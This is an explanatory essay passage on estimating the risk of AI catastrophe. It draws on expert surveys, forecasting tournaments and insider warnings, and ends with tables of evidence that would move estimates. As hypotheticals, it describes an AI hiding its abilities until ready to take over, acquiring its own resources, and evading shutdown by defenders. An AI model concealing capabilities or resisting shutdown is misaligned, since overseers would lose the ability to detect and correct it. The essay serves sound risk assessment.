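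A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study suggested that the two sides argue so differently because sceptics can say that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will come. That explanation takes a longer argument, with more steps that could be wrong. Another reader replied that this does not make long arguments about the future any more reliable.

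The short history of AI agents provides almost no reassurance. Even if the risk of catastrophe were 45 per cent a year, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of going five years without one. A longer record would help only if the systems stayed much the same, but they change every few months.

Scenarios are useful mainly for finding the assumption a plan depends on. They are poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. For the same reason, refuting one story barely weakens the general claim. A thorough search for a workable route to catastrophe is better evidence. If a good team had a 50 per cent chance of finding a route that existed, failing to find one would lower an estimate of 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent.

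### If a dangerous system would look harmless

A system planning a takeover would have good reason to behave well and hide its abilities until it was ready. If such a system had a 95 per cent chance of showing no warning signs in a given year, and a safe system were certain to show none, a year without warning signs would have a likelihood ratio of 0.95 and would lower an estimate of 5 per cent only to 4.8 per cent.

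Critics object that this makes the claim untestable, because any good behaviour can be dismissed as the AI hiding how dangerous it is. Dismissing good behaviour entirely is a mistake. If an alarming result raises an estimate, the lack of one has to lower it, at least slightly. The worried group in the 2023 study followed this rule, with a median estimate of 25 per cent if METR found the dangerous abilities by 2030 and 22.8 per cent if it did not.

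Other evidence would reassure the group much more. Its median estimate would fall to 2 per cent if there were a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it expected to work. It would fall to 8 per cent if developers built a capable language model that would never describe violence, whatever the input, and there were sound theoretical reasons to believe this. Several participants cared less about preventing descriptions of violence than about the understanding of language models that such a guarantee would require.

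Models would need skill to hide their abilities, and they are unlikely to acquire it all at once. The first models to try would probably do it badly, so if years of careful searching caught no failed attempts, that would be evidence against a hidden danger. The evidence would be weaker if capabilities jumped suddenly, or if developers trained models in ways that taught them to conceal better.

Much of the argument concerns things a model cannot hide by giving bad answers. A catastrophe may require robots, factories, weapons, money or control of a power grid, and people can look for all of these directly. As Kovarik and colleagues warn, the decisive experiment is too dangerous to run, but people can still check the separate steps.

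### What experts estimate

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. If organisations took no additional measures, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at an average of 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21 per cent for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. With cost-effective precautions, both averages fell to 12 per cent.

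In the survey, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to things like rights and democracy. An AI failure as costly as Hurricane Katrina would therefore qualify even if nobody died. *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (Axios, 2026) reported the result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or of mass harm that could kill millions, leaving out the financial threshold. The survey is evidence that many specialists expect serious harm soon, but its questions did not cover existential catastrophe.

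The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for the survey may be more worried than other experts, and that their respondents had no proven record of forecasting. Experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks, but we cannot add these figures together because a single disaster could count under several risks.

Earlier surveys covered much worse outcomes. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, which it describes in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives the tournament's median estimates for extinction.

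| Who answered | Outcome | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on AI risk, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
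| Worried experts, end of 2023 study | Extinction, or collapse lasting a million years | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, end of 2023 study | Extinction, or collapse lasting a million years | 2100 | 0.12% |

The definitions differ too much for anyone to average these figures. Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate includes a future in which people survived in large numbers but AI ruled them permanently, whereas the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues included such a future only if the economy also collapsed.

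On 38 tournament questions resolved by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. But both groups underestimated AI progress. For advances that did happen, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters only 9.7 per cent. This is a reason to prefer the experts' forecasts of how capable AI will become, but not necessarily their forecasts of how many people would survive a pandemic.

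VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, report that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones.

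These researchers have seen models that outsiders have not, so their alarm deserves some weight. But they published no evidence for the probability, and VandeHei and Allen call the warnings impossible to validate. Critics suspect the companies of exaggerating how powerful their products are in order to raise their valuations. That motive doesn't explain a resignation well, though it may explain some of what executives say.

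Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent in August, but told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports his estimate alongside the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 per cent and the view of Yann LeCun, another pioneer, that such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. People also mean different things by "doom", from extinction to a loss of control over society.

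Lower estimates from such researchers could also reassure people. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median estimate of the worried group in the 2023 study would fall from 25 to 6 per cent. One of the five is Paul Christiano, who has long warned publicly of an AI takeover.

### Whether such numbers can guide policy

Hinton's remark fairly summarizes the case against using these numbers. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction either, but the AI Futures Project's prediction of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 will soon prove right or wrong.

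The answers also vary with how long people think and how the question is worded. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the worried group how its estimate of an existential catastrophe would change if AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the group's median rose to 37 per cent. After about an hour, it was 17 per cent, below its original estimate. In the AI Impacts survey, the median was 5 per cent for extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances in general. Other respondents, who were asked only about cases caused by people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent, even though those cases are a subset of the first and so cannot be more likely.

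The usual answer is that governments have to act on some view of the risk, and refusing to state a number only hides that view. A precise number is often unnecessary. One sceptic in the 2023 study considered even a 1 per cent risk high. Another participant thought governments should respond in the same way whether the chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying was 1 per cent or 25 per cent.

Rules for reporting incidents would be worth having whether the probability of an existential catastrophe is 0.12 per cent or 20 per cent. Stopping the development of advanced AI is a harder decision because it would mean giving up or delaying medical and economic benefits, and whether that is worthwhile could depend on which figure is closer to the truth. Estimates this unreliable should not settle such a decision alone, but governments can identify what evidence would change them and fund research to gather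 it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that, within nine months, both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact. More of the 2022 tournament's questions will have answers by 2030, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* proposes checking whether the people who do best on them hold different views about long-term risks.

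### What would favour each side

*Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed arguments about AI risk by leading optimists and pessimists on a popular podcast, and found that the two sides disagreed mainly about causes and predictions rather than values. Facts could therefore settle much of the dispute in principle, though this may take a long time. The worried group in the 2023 study expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. Learning METR's eventual finding would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 points on average.

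Spectacular AI achievements may not change the estimate much. In 2023, both groups thought AI was unlikely to solve new mathematical problems by 2030, and neither would have become much more worried if it did. OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture appears to be such an achievement.

Rosenberg and colleagues traced the dispute to four questions: how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it will remain to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. These overlap with the six steps of the argument for catastrophe. For each step, an observation within the next five years could favour either side:

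| Step | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Agents complete months of unfamiliar work that needs judgment, without help | Agents keep improving at tasks a computer can check but stay poor at judgment |
| Catastrophic course | A model keeps pursuing an unintended aim across different tasks and after retraining | Researchers reliably find and remove aims that colleagues have secretly planted in models |
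| Resources | An agent that nobody controls pays for its own hardware for months | Agents given starting money in realistic trials regularly run out or fail banks' checks |
| Avoiding shutdown | A company and the police search for an agent for months and cannot remove it | Defenders stop well-hidden agents within hours in repeated surprise drills |
| Decisive harm or power | An army comes to depend on AI to operate most of its weapons | Armies show in regular exercises that they can disconnect their AI and keep control of their weapons |
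| Permanence | Mines, power stations and chip factories run for a year with almost no workers | Robots still need people for routine repairs, and factories make too few to replace them |

An AI agent surviving a long search would be a strong reason to raise the estimate, because its survival would be hard to explain if shutdown were easy. Continued weakness at judgment would be a good reason to lower the estimate for current systems but a weaker reason to lower it for their successors, since earlier weaknesses have sometimes disappeared within a year.

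Most of the evidence that would raise the estimate would come from events that nobody should try to cause. Companies and governments could start now on several experiments that might lower it, such as surprise drills and tests of whether investigators can find aims deliberately planted in an AI system. If the defenders did badly, the estimate would rise instead, but people would still have time to improve their defences.
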